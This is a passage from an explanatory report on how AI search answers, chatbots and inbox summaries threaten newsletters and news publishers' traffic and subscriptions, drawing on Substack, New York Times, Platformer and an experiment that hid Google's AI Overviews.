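| 100% | "Google Zero" | Hypothetical | 500 | $40,000 |

The newsletter would take years to reach these levels. If it lost 60% of its search visits overnight, it would still have about 880 paying subscribers a year later.

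Axios suggests that large publishers lost less because readers know their names and come to them directly. Chartbeat's grouping could also explain part of the difference. If it sorted sites by their size at the end of the two years, a medium site that lost most of its readers would count as small, making small publishers' losses look worse. Chartbeat's data also comes from websites that use its analytics and revenue tools, which are likely to include few one-person newsletters. The 60% figure therefore suggests a risk to newsletters but is not a reliable measure of their losses.

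### Publishers that turned to subscriptions

The Verge responded to falling Google traffic by relying more on subscriptions. Its publisher, Helen Havlak, told the US radio network NPR that much of the decline matched the rise of AI Overviews, in a story that Michigan Public carried as *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). The site also promoted newsletters and podcasts, and let readers follow particular writers and topics. It was still publishing in October 2026, but NPR's story includes no subscriber numbers, so it's unclear how much of the lost income subscriptions replaced.

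The travel blog The Planet D depended on traffic. Its visits fell by 90% after Google introduced AI Overviews, and it then closed. By contrast, NPR describes specialised publications with steady subscription income as better protected.

Early results can make a move to subscriptions look more successful than it is. A site with a loyal audience can sell to people who already know it, and many of those willing to pay may subscribe in the first year. After that, the site needs new readers to replace the subscribers who cancel, and fewer of them now arrive from search.

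### Visits, sign-ups and the role of AI

None of these records isolates AI as the cause. The Reuters Institute says it is unclear how much of the one-third fall comes from AI Overviews, and Google says its overall click volume has been "relatively stable". In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues that AI isn't the root cause, because direct visits and searches for publishers' names had been falling for some time.

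The records also measure visits, page views or clicks, not sign-ups. In the example newsletter, only 500 of the 20,000 monthly search visits lead to a sign-up. If AI answers removed 12,000 visits, all from people who wanted one fact and would have left without signing up, the newsletter would lose no sign-ups. The sign-up rate among the remaining search visitors would rise from 2.5% to 6.25%. If the rate instead stayed at 2.5%, the newsletter would lose 300 sign-ups a month. A writer who records sign-ups by source can see which case is closer to what happened.

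## The case that subscriptions and newsletters will hold

Many newsletter writers expect to survive a large loss of search visits. A subscription business earns most of its money from people who already know the publication, and those people come back through email, an app or a bookmark instead of an answer engine. Most keep paying long after they sign up. Writers made this case repeatedly in late 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the "newsletter bonanza" was slowing down and New York magazine described similar trouble at Substack.

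### What subscribers pay for

G. Elliott Morris writes the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers, and David Nir publishes The Downballot, which covers elections. *The future of media belongs to the Sickos* (Morris and Nir, 2026) argues that a good newsletter sells a relationship more than it sells articles. A newsletter can cost about as much as a newspaper that publishes dozens of stories a day, which makes it terrible value per story. Readers pay anyway because they trust one person's judgement about what matters. They also like exchanging emails with the writer and talking to other readers. Many subscribers to the two newsletters have little interest in the most technical posts.

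If Morris and Nir are right, an AI summary of a new poll does them little harm. Free summaries could even make a trusted writer more valuable, because readers who can get a competent summary of anything may care more about whose judgement they are reading.

Both newsletters had just had their best quarters ever for subscribers and revenue. But they cover polls and elections, and the US midterms took place in November 2026, so a quarter without an election would be a harder test.

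If the example newsletter lost 60% of its search visits, it would gain 28 new payers a month instead of 40. To keep 1,000 payers through loyalty, it would have to cut monthly churn from 4% to 2.8%. The average payer would then stay for about 36 months, almost twice the longest typical stay in the beehiiv report. The newsletter could instead let its payers fall to 700 and keep revenue the same by raising the price from $80 to about $114, if the increase drove nobody away.

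A 22% fall in search visits, the figure for large publishers, would be much easier to offset. Subscribers would need to stay an average of 28 months, or the newsletter would need to charge about $90.

### Email is less direct than it was

Publishers took up newsletters because email let them reach readers directly. In *The AI-driven newsletter apocalypse is coming*, Werdmuller (2026) thinks this advantage is disappearing. Email providers now use AI to sort and summarise inboxes, which puts another company's software between the writer and the reader. Werdmuller expects the slowdown in newsletters to become a decline.

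Some readers have already stopped opening their email. *Was 2026 'peak newsletter'?* (Newton, 2026) quotes Peter Yang, who makes AI tutorials and has an AI agent read most of his messages. Another person told Newton that he hadn't checked his email himself in about six months. Both are technology enthusiasts on X, and Newton warns against generalising from them.

Broader measures of newsletter engagement have barely moved so far. *The Newsletter Boom Is Losing Steam* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Journal's report, which cites data from the marketing company Omeda. The share of newsletters opened slipped from 34% to 33% between the start of 2025 and late 2026, and clicks on their links also fell. Beehiiv's chief executive, Tyler Denk, says open rates on its platform have held steady.

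Inbox summaries threaten advertising sooner than subscriptions, because advertisers need readers to see the ad, while a subscriber who reads only the summary has still paid for the month. She may cancel sooner, though, if she stops noticing the writer. Tharp (2026), whose own newsletter gets most of its revenue from ads, makes this point in *The political newsletter boom isn't over*. Isaac Saul, who writes the political newsletter Tangle, expects inbox sorting to help publishers. In a post that Newton quotes, he predicts that it will bury retailers' marketing emails and leave more room for journalism.

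### The New York Times is still growing

The New York Times added a net 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 and reached 13.76 million total subscribers, according to Owen (2026), in *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*. All but 540,000 subscribe only to digital products. Katz (2026), in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*, reports that digital subscriptions brought in $421.3 million, more than half of the company's revenue for the quarter and 14.6% more than a year earlier.

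Most of that increase came from having more subscribers. *New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers in third quarter* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the number of digital-only subscribers rose by 12.4% over the year, so revenue per subscriber grew by less than 2%. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue per subscriber had grown by 3.6%, which PPC Land attributes mainly to price rises and the end of introductory discounts.

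Bundles may have contributed too, since the Times also sells games, recipes and sports coverage. Subscription Insider's *NY Times Adds 280,000 Digital-Only Subscribers as Gains Slow* points out that the company's second-quarter report left out how many new subscribers chose the bundle, how long subscribers to each product stay, and how many still pay introductory prices. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many people joined for the news.

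Growth has also been uneven. The table combines the latest quarter with PPC Land's figures for the previous five.

| Quarter | Digital subscribers added, after cancellations |
|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 230,000 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 460,000 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 450,000 |
| First quarter 2026 | 310,000 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 280,000 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 420,000 |

The latest figure is 9% lower than in the same quarter of 2025, but the company needs to add only about 250,000 subscribers a quarter to reach its target of 15 million by the end of 2027.

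Wirecutter, the New York Times Company's product-review site, depends on search more than the rest of the company does and earns commissions when readers buy what it recommends. Owen notes that AI is reducing its search traffic and that it is looking for other income, although its commissions rose in the third quarter. When an investor asked whether subscribers might use AI agents to haggle over prices, chief executive Meredith Kopit Levien said the company had seen no impact so far and could block particular tools.

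The Times is therefore good evidence that a famous publisher can add subscribers while search traffic to news sites falls. Few publishers have its name recognition, range of products or marketing budget, so its results are a weak guide to the prospects of a regional newspaper and a weaker one to those of a single-writer newsletter.

### Substack has stopped announcing milestones

Substack announced 1 million paid subscriptions in 2021, 2 million in 2023, 3 million and then 4 million in 2024, and 5 million in March 2025. Johnson (2026), in *Why everyone in media is freaking out about Substack*, notes that the company has announced no milestone in the 21 months since and that co-founder Hamish McKenzie still cites 5 million. Owens, in *Is Substack’s subscription growth slowing down?*, estimates the earlier pace at roughly a million a year. At that pace, Substack would have passed 6 million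 around March 2026.

Substack's chief financial officer, Rishi Garg, denies that growth has slowed. Newsroom America's *Newsletter Boom Under Scrutiny as Substack and Beehiiv Face Doubts* (2026) quotes him as saying the company is "growing dramatically on all sides of the network", but the claim came without numbers. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers Substack and publishes on it, says paid subscriptions have fallen overall. Johnson's view that growth has slowed a lot but the platform probably isn't shrinking fits the public evidence better than either claim.

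One figure from Substack seems to point the other way. In October 2025, the company said it had added 32 million free subscriptions and nearly 500,000 paid ones in three months, according to The Blog Herald. If the paid figure were net of cancellations, Substack would have reached 6 million paid subscriptions by early 2026 at that rate. It more likely counts new subscriptions before cancellations. Sacra estimates that a typical newsletter loses half its paid subscriptions in a year, which would mean about 800,000 cancellations across the platform every three months. Half a million new subscriptions wouldn't replace those, so either churn is lower than Sacra estimates or Substack counted only some of the new subscriptions.

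Price rises can't increase a count of subscriptions, but the count includes some readers more than once because they pay for several newsletters. It can also jump when a well-known writer brings an existing audience, so part of Substack's past growth came from readers the platform didn't have to find.

### How discovery inside Substack works

Writers on Substack can find readers without Google. When someone signs up for a newsletter, Substack shows her other newsletters that its writer recommends, and she can join those too. The app also has a feed of short posts called Notes, where she sees strangers' notes if a writer she follows reposts them. When she decides to pay for a second newsletter, Substack already has her card details, so she can subscribe with one click.

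In an older post to writers, Substack said its network brought in more than 30% of new free subscriptions and around 10% of new paid ones. Sacra's analysts credit the iPhone app with more than 30% of all paid subscriptions. Both figures may be right, because Substack's covers readers who discovered a newsletter through the network, while Sacra's may include people who found the writer through Google or a podcast and later paid in the app. Writers have had little way to check. Sacra's *Substack's Discovery-Driven Monetization* quotes Justin Gage of Technically saying that Substack had no graph of where recent subscribers came from.

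Substack's own figures imply that a free subscriber from its network is worth much less than one from elsewhere. The network supplies 30% of free subscriptions but only 10% of paid ones, so its sign-ups convert to paid at about a quarter of the rate of others. In the example newsletter, that would mean a paid conversion rate of about 1% instead of 4%, and a sign-up worth $1.73 instead of $6.67. If the newsletter lost 300 search sign-ups a month to AI answers, it would need almost 1,200 a month from the network to replace the lost paid subscribers.

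Sacra's *Writing New Content Drives Signups* reports that recommendations brought the popular newsletter Technically 10,000 free subscribers in about four months, or about 2,500 a month, though most of them never paid.

Other platforms advertise similar tools. Patreon, where fans pay creators for memberships, told Digiday that its recommendations and explore page bring creators more than $200 million a year. It also said that more than half of a creator's new revenue comes from fans who are already on Patreon, but those fans may still have found the creator elsewhere, such as on YouTube.

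Writers who rely on a platform's feed have a new gatekeeper. Substack decides what its feed shows, much as Google decides how to rank links, and a change to the feed could cut a newsletter's sign-ups overnight. But writers are in a somewhat better position than they were with Google. Substack takes a tenth of what readers pay, so it earns more when more people subscribe, and writers who leave can take their email lists with them.

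Substack's interests may shift as it builds an advertising business. *Substack adds three formats that let brands pay to open paywalled posts* (Rijo, 2026) describes a plan for companies to fund a month of paid access for free readers. Brands would then pay for the sample that writers once gave away. Substack announced the plan in October 2026 without giving prices or a launch date.

### Finding readers without search or a feed

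Much of a newsletter's growth comes from other people's audiences. Gage told Sacra that new posts were Technically's main source of growth, partly because subscribers forwarded them. A guest post in Lenny Rachitsky's newsletter brought in many readers who were already interested in the subject. After an IBM sales leader mentioned Technically in a keynote, a group of people at one company signed up.

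Podcasts and video can also bring in readers. Morris and Nir host a podcast together, which introduces each of them to the other's readers. *Substack’s app is driving paid subscriptions for creators* (Owens, 2026) profiles Amy Suto, who gives career advice for writers to a large TikTok audience. Her Substack has more than 1,000 paying subscribers, about as many as the example newsletter, and they pay for a selection of freelance job openings. Larger media businesses are also starting newsletters. The Ringer, Bill Simmons's sports and culture company, and Piers Morgan's Uncensored both launched theirs in autumn 2026 to reach more people by email.

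These methods are hardest for writers without an audience. A guest post requires a host who thinks the writer is worth introducing, and a podcast needs listeners before it can send people to a newsletter. A useful post that ranked well on Google could bring in strangers even if nobody had heard of its author.

### Subscription fatigue

Some established newsletters have stopped growing for reasons that may have little to do with search. Jarvey (2026), in *Peak Newsletter?*, interviewed Lorenz, whose newsletter User Mag has 97,000 subscribers and lost a third of its paying subscribers within several months. Another writer of a very popular newsletter suspected that the industry had reached a "subscriber saturation point". Readers have limited budgets, and five newsletters at $80 a year each cost $400 a year.

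In *It's getting harder to sell a newsletter*, technology writer Jared Newman (2026) reports that the number of people paying for Advisorator, a technology advice newsletter, stayed roughly flat from January to October 2026. Cancellations were not much faster than before, but new subscribers were harder to find and sales brought in fewer of them. Newman blames email fatigue, subscription fatigue and the economy. Free sign-ups were also slowing, especially at Cord Cutter Weekly, Newman's newsletter about replacing cable television, and Newman blames Google and ChatGPT for that slowdown. If Newman is right, fatigue and the economy are holding down paid subscriptions now, while AI is reducing the number of people who might pay later.

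Beehiiv has also attributed a fall in sign-ups partly to AI-driven changes in search. According to Faisal, an investor note recorded a fall of nearly 22% in the third quarter of 2026, when the company missed its revenue target. Beehiiv earns money by charging writers for its software, so those sign-ups may well be writers opening accounts. The figure therefore doesn't establish that readers joined fewer lists. Denk says the following quarter is the best in the company's history.

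Jarvey found that some other newsletters were having their most profitable months ever. We can't tell much about the typical newsletter from either group's stories. Newton quotes the newsletter writer Ryan Broderick, who joked that struggling writers read the Journal's article as proof that their troubles weren't their fault, while successful ones thought the article was wrong.

### Established writers and newcomers

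A small number of writers earn a large part of the money. *Publishing app Substack joins $1bn club* (Ball, 2025) reports that about 50,000 publishers earned something from Substack, more than 50 earned over $1 million a year, and the top ten together earned around $40 million. Sacra estimates that readers pay $450 million a year in total. Subtracting $40 million for the top ten and at least $1 million for each of the next 40 leaves the remaining publishers with an average of no more than about $7,400 a year before fees. The example newsletter earns more than ten times that average.

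Newton finds that saturation is making it harder for new writers to gain momentum. Over two years, several prominent Substack writers complained to Newton that it was hard to turn free readers into paying ones, particularly at the start. Platforms also compete mainly for people who already have an audience. Faisal reports that Patreon has offered some creators several years of guaranteed pay based on their current earnings.

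Growth among political newsletters is similarly uneven. Tharp found that dozens of them on Substack each added tens of thousands of subscribers between June 2025 and June 2026. Most have grown slowly since then, while a few have continued to make large gains. These counts include both free and paying subscribers, and some newsletters shrank because their writers removed inactive addresses. Tharp expects original reporting, analysis and data to keep attracting readers, but thinks that opinion writers who sound like everyone else will probably stall and that people who mainly collect links are already losing out to readers' own AI agents.

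Chatbots send newsletters few new readers. Newton cites a Beehiiv report that AI bots made hundreds of millions of requests to its newsletters in 30 days and produced 58,000 visits. At the example's sign-up rate of 2.5%, those visits would bring 1,450 new free subscribers across all the newsletters on the platform.

The same fall in search traffic therefore hurts a new newsletter sooner than an established one. A year after losing 60% of its search visits, the example newsletter would have 12% fewer paying subscribers. An otherwise identical newsletter that launched on the day of the fall would end its first year with about 270 paying subscribers instead of 390, or 30% fewer.

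## The case that AI can replace the paid newsletter itself

An established newsletter can lose many of its search visits and still survive for years on its existing subscribers, provided they keep paying. Some writers doubt they will. If AI can supply most of what a paid edition contains, the greater danger is that subscribers will decide they no longer need the newsletter and won't renew.

In April 2026, Casey Newton acted on this worry by changing what subscribers get for their money at Platformer, a paid newsletter about technology companies. Newton gave AI as the main reason.

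### What Platformer changed

Platformer had thousands of paying subscribers and 200,000 free ones in September 2025, but its growth had slowed. Newton mostly blamed a lack of scoops, since revenue tended to follow them. He also blamed the decision to leave Substack and X, which had both brought in readers. His explanation did not include AI, but he already suspected that the links under each column were losing value, because at least 80% of them were stories he had first seen on Techmeme, a site that gathers technology news.

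Seven months later, Newton wrote in Platformer that the newsletter relied on original reporting, news analysis and link roundups, and that the roundups had already become a commodity. In January he had built an automated briefing that picked and summarised stories overnight, and it found interesting ones about as well as he did. He thought analysis might be next, because chatbots had become better at answering questions like how a piece of news affects a company's rivals or what regulators might do about it. Newton conceded that they still had far less authority than a specialist, but he expected some of the executives, policy staff and communications teams who read Platformer to use them anyway, because an agent can fit a briefing to one person's job and answer questions about it.

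Reporting is harder to automate, because someone has to win sources' trust, meet them and check what they say. Three columns a week left Newton little time for that, so he gave up the fixed schedule.

| | Before | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free readers | One column a week | One column a week |
| Paying readers | Three columns a week | The free column, a Thursday column of reporting notes and readers' questions, and other stories when they are ready |
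| Side Quests, a long list of links | At the end of columns | Dropped |
| Following, a briefing on the day's news and reactions to it | After columns, and sometimes as a separate email to paying readers | No change |

Platformer cut the columns it promised paying subscribers from three a week to two, although Newton expected that in many weeks they would still hear from it three times.

Newton called this an experiment. A Thursday column was still appearing at the end of October, when it carried Newton's *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common* (2026). But the results are hard to judge because no subscription figures from before and after the change appear to be public. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because Newton left a New York Times podcast in September and started another with NPR, as Newton's *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) explains.

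Owen points out in a Nieman Lab article, quoted in Roush's *How one independent tech journalist is competing with AI* (2026), that Platformer's readers are also more likely than most to use AI, but expects newsletters about politics and business to face the same problem soon.

### What extra cancellations would cost

A small rise in churn would hurt the example newsletter as much as a large fall in search traffic. In the table, the newsletter still gets 40 new paying subscribers a month, and only the churn changes.

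| Monthly churn | Steady number of payers | Yearly revenue | Fall in search visits with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,000 | $80,000 | None |
| 5% | 800 | $64,000 | 40% |
| 6% | 667 | $53,300 | 67% |
| 8% | 500 | $40,000 | 100% |

If churn rose to 5% and search visits also fell by 40%, the newsletter would settle at 640 payers and $51,200 a year.

Cancellations might be slow to appear because the example's readers pay by the year. A subscriber who switches to a chatbot in March may not cancel until her renewal in January. Steady churn in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence about tools that many people have only just started using.

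Data on what people do after cancelling is scarce. YipitData's *The Share of The New York Times Churners With Another Paid-News Subscription* used emailed receipts to follow 662 Americans who cancelled the Times in 2025. The share who paid for the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post or The Atlantic fell from 10.0% in the second half of 2024 to 5.6% between March and August 2026. Most evidently didn't switch to one of those rivals, which is what we'd expect if free AI answers had become good enough, but also if people were saving money or had tired of the news. The drop is also small, at about 30 people.

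### Briefings from personal agents

The evidence that people replace newsletters with a personal agent comes almost entirely from enthusiasts. One of them, Peter Yang, told Newton that he gives his agent anything "pure news/advice/tips" and then asks it for details. Yang's agent still reads newsletters, so writers can still charge for them, but writers earn nothing when an agent builds a briefing from free web pages.

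Writers who specialise in links have reacted in different ways. Downes (2026), who runs a free newsletter about learning, had raised only 15% of the money needed to continue and was coming to accept that people might not need it any more. In *Some changes to this newsletter*, Owens planned to send link roundups every weekday rather than twice a week, and cut the annual price from $150 to $80. More links for about half the price would fit Newton's view that curation is losing value, though Owens may just have wanted more subscribers.

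### Chatbots that explain the news

Surveys cover chatbots more than agents. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called it their main source. The most common use, reported by 42% of users, was asking follow-up questions, which an ordinary email can't answer. Use did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, according to Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

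In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 9% of American adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes. About half of those who got any news this way said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate.

Low average use of chatbots for news may understate the risk to paid newsletters. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news readers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Intensive readers are also the most likely to pay. However, they may be using chatbots alongside their subscriptions. The share of people who pay for online news across 20 countries stayed at 17% in 2026, and the Reuters Institute reports that news enthusiasts are about as willing to pay as before. A drop among newsletter subscribers alone could be too small to show up in those figures.

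### Summaries inside the inbox

Google announced an AI Inbox for Gmail in January 2026, Charles (2026) noted in *Google's AI Inbox + Growth Lessons*. Gmail could already summarise a single email thread. The new tab summarises across the whole inbox, according to Anushka Ventures' *Is Gemini the new enemy at the inbox gate?*. By late November it had reached Newton's work account, where it showed Google's guesses about which messages most needed attention, Newsroom America reports.

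A good summary of a newsletter gives subscribers less reason to open it, but nobody knows how often they skip it as a result. Senders count an email as opened when an image inside it loads. Apple's mail software loads images in advance, so The Rebooting's *The newsletter bubble* calls open rates meaningless. Open rates have fallen one point since early 2025, but reading could have fallen much more or not at all.

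Tim Huelskamp, who runs the newsletter company 1440, says publishers should make the product so good that people want to open it. Werdmuller thinks publishers who do nothing else are surrendering to the companies that control the inbox, and would rather see them invest in open social networks. Taylor Lorenz, who lost a third of her paying subscribers, told Jarvey she doesn't expect people to be reading email newsletters in five years. Dan Oshinsky, an email consultant, told Jarvey there are still many success stories and no sign of a peak. Lorenz and Oshinsky are both making forecasts, and Oshinsky earns a living from newsletters.

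### Paywalled facts in free answers

A good paywall keeps crawlers from reading a post, but a chatbot can still get the facts from other sources. Suppose a newsletter tells paying subscribers that a company is about to close a research team. Other outlets soon report the news in free articles that credit the newsletter, and a chatbot can answer from those without having seen the original.

One journalist in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), a study of local reporters, said that AI doesn't get past paywalls but collects public and often inaccurate information. Two others believed that summaries on Google made readers less willing to pay. These are journalists' impressions and don't show that any reader cancelled.

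*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes this as a further step in breaking up the news. The web split newspapers into separate articles, and AI now splits articles into facts and comments. A newsletter sells the two together, so if the most valuable fact in an issue is free elsewhere within a day, the commentary has to justify more of the price.

### Which paid writing is easiest to replace

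Newton found that Platformer's revenue rose with its scoops, even though breaking news spreads fastest. One explanation is that free coverage elsewhere advertises the newsletter, and people subscribe hoping to see the next scoop first. If chatbots repeat the news without naming the newsletter, the newsletter loses that advertising too.

Newton expects AI to devalue writing without original reporting or proprietary data. But AI can repeat a single published number as easily as a scoop. A database that subscribers search every week is safer, because the latest figures stay behind the login.

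How-to advice looks easier for AI to replace, because a chatbot can fit its instructions to the reader's own phone or tax return. But cancellations at Newman's technology advice newsletter had barely sped up by October 2026.

Platformer has tested more directly whether AI can write a newsletter's analysis. For *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, published in August 2026, staff writer Ella Markianos built an imitation of her boss, Newton, on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. She gave it almost six years of posts, Newton's edits to her drafts and nearly a year of the team's private chats. Newton accepted its first story idea. The imitation broke down partway through writing the column, but with some help it produced one that Markianos thought was pretty good. It made about one factual error every two columns. It was worse at editing, where about 70% of its comments missed the point, and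 worse still at joking with colleagues.

A subscriber's imitation would probably be weaker, because she would not have the private edits and chats. The only judges work at Platformer, and Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The test shows that AI can come close to Platformer's analysis, but it did not measure whether subscribers would stop paying for the original.

AI summaries remove much of a writer's voice. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries from three browsers. Of the articles with a personal tone, 72.7% got a more objective summary, and 78.0% of the most engaging articles got a less engaging one. A reader who subscribes for the writer's jokes loses most of what she paid for, but one who subscribes to keep up with an industry may prefer the summary, because 80.3% of the articles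 that were hard to follow got a clearer one.

AI can't easily copy a community of subscribers, but many newsletters don't have one. Platformer failed to build one because technology executives and employees didn't feel safe commenting where others could see. A community's public posts can also feed AI answers. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) notes that earlier research looked at sites like Wikipedia, which mostly hold facts. Newton wrote in October 2026 that AI search was also killing traffic to Reddit, which is mostly conversation. Private groups are safer, since crawlers can't read them and members can get replies from people they know.

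### Trust, selection and belonging

Defenders of newsletters reply that rivals have always copied facts within hours, and people subscribed anyway because they were paying for trust, selection and belonging. Morris and Nir make a similar argument. Dan Primack, who writes a newsletter about venture capital for Axios, told Newton that people have been declaring email newsletters dead for two decades.

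Selection is the weakest part of this reply, because Newton chooses technology stories for a living and his own automated briefing did it about as well.

Trust is a better defence. The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, although the figure is 44% among those who use them. Digital Content Next's *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news* (2025) describes a study in which some readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a German newspaper, took a quiz on telling real photographs from AI-made ones. Exposure to AI fakes made people more worried about the media in general but more loyal to a newspaper they trusted. That is encouraging for a writer with a good reputation, but the study was about fakes, and an accurate AI summary does not alarm readers in the same way.

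Belonging matters to many subscribers, though less than the writing does. According to the Reuters Institute, 46% of people who pay for online news cite values, such as supporting journalism, while 81% pay at least partly for the content. A newsletter that readers want to support can keep some of them even after AI copies much of its content, but one they buy only for information can't count on keeping them.

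### Willingness to pay for a human writer

Readers tend to rate writing lower when they think AI produced it. In *AI in the Newsroom*, Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025) described a fictional news outlet to 1,261 Germans, who trusted it less if AI wrote the news, particularly news about politics. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, 2,011 Americans rated news attributed to AI as poorly as news from the opposing political side, and were just as reluctant to read it.

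The preference for human writing is harder to find when people have to give up money or effort. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that AI had. The AI label lowered readers' opinion of the story, but it didn't change how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give to finish it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that fewer people chose to subscribe when news articles carried a detailed account of how AI had helped, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A one-line notice had little effect.

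These experiments tested labels on the writing. None offered people the choice that newsletter subscribers now have, between paying for a person's writing and getting an AI summary of the same news free. A reader could prefer human writers and still cancel, because the free version is good enough and canceling saves $80.

Substack is betting that readers really do prefer human writing. *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026) reports that the company added a tool in July 2026 that estimates how much of a post is AI text. Chief executive Chris Best said that undisclosed AI writing undermines trust and threatens writers' livelihoods. Many writers objected in the comments. One of them, Monica Herbet, uses AI but supplies the stories, opinions and final judgement herself, and thinks her readers can tell that a real woman is behind the writing.

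## How far AI answers explain the loss of visits

Publishers lost a third or more of their Google visits in one year while AI answers spread through the results page, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the answers caused the loss. Google denies that its AI features have greatly reduced overall traffic to websites, and some people who manage search traffic for newspapers blame older problems. An experiment in early 2026 separated the effect of AI Overviews from most other possible causes. Its results imply that Overviews reduce clicks from Google's results to outside websites by about a sixth.

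### Google's account of its traffic

Google's fullest public statement is *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), by Liz Reid, the company's head of Search. Reid wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which she defined as visits where people don't quickly go back to the results. She argued that an AI answer may satisfy someone who wants the date of the next full moon, but people with harder questions still click, and they search more than they used to. She also wrote that some sites lose visits as people turn to forums, videos and podcasts, while others gain.

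Google gave no numbers to support this. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that AI Overviews had launched in the US more than a year before, so a comparison with the previous year could miss their early effect. Press Gazette also reports the objection that any stability in the total mostly benefits giants like Reddit and Google's own YouTube.

Total clicks from Google can also stay stable while clicks per search fall sharply. If AI answers cut clicks per search by 16%, a 19% increase in searches would keep the total the same. The extra searches wouldn't help a newsletter if they led to other sites.

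Google's later statements have the same problem. In July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior vice president, wrote that AI features alone were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (2026) notes that Google gave no baseline or method for the figure. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by November Reid had told an interviewer that people want "AI and the web", and had given examples of sites that AI can and can't easily replace.

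On 1 December 2026, Google began reporting clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search Console, its free tool for site owners (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Google said that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a handful of sites and found that this wasn't true of most of them, though they weren't a representative sample. The new reports can't show how much traffic publishers have lost to AI answers, because they count only people who clicked and not how many more would have clicked without the AI answer.

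### Other reasons for the decline

The Daily Mail's director of search, Carly Steven, told Digiday that AI Overviews had "exacerbated an existing problem" but weren't the root cause. Steven's employer gave Britain's competition regulator the 89% figure, but the two positions are compatible because most of the paper's searches don't show an Overview. Steven told Tobitt that Overviews appeared on mobile phones for only about 12% of the search terms the paper tracked in Britain and 19% in the US, excluding searches for its name. More than 60% of the paper's visits are direct, and more than 60% of its search visits come from searches for the brand.

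Most publishers can't count on that kind of habit, which has been weakening for years. According to Clarkson-Bennett's article in Search Engine Journal, searches for the Daily Mail's name have declined since peaking in 2013, more than a decade before AI Overviews, so AI can't have started the decline. Readers have formed habits elsewhere. Direct visits to TikTok rose by 57% over the period the article covers, and those to Substack more than tripled from a small base. But fading habits mainly explain why publications lose readers who already knew them. They explain less about lost visits to a newsletter's free posts, which are meant to reach new readers.

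Google can also reduce publishers' visits by changing how it ranks pages. Reddit's visits from search rose by 114% over the same period, and some of those clicks probably used to go to publishers. Google calls its largest ranking changes core updates. After the December 2025 update, a search editor at the Wall Street Journal wrote that news publishers in India "got walloped", and a search consultant saw heavy losses at publishers elsewhere, according to MediaPost. One publisher's head of audience told Digiday that it was hard to distinguish the effects of a core update from those of AI Overviews.

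People may also be avoiding the news, or finding less of it interesting after an election. Either would reduce visits from every source, but total page views at Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, so a general loss of interest in news can't explain much of the fall in visits from search. Axios reports that page views from Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, fell by 15% between December 2024 and December 2025. People don't type questions into Discover, so AI answers to searches probably didn't cause that decline.

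Search traffic can also look healthier than it is when the figures include Discover. According to Chartbeat data described in Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search*, search supplied 19% of visits to 565 British and American news publishers, about the same share as in 2019. That share includes visits from Discover, which had become the main source of visits from Google.

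### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

These causes are hard to separate using traffic records because they all affected publishers at the same time. Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by changing the results page for randomly chosen people.

The experiment included 1,065 Americans recruited through Prolific, a paid research website. All of them used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had browsed actively over the previous 20 days. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The extension left Google's results unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode instead of the ordinary results page.

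The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an Overview to someone in the hidden group, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. More than 95% of people in the two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so they had little reason to behave differently.

The two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google triggered an Overview on about 42% of them.

| | Ordinary Google | Overviews hidden |
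|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that didn't** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The Overviews reduced outside clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Ranking updates, changing habits and the news cycle can't explain that gap, because they affected both groups equally. The groups also differed little on searches without an Overview, where the extension changed nothing, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

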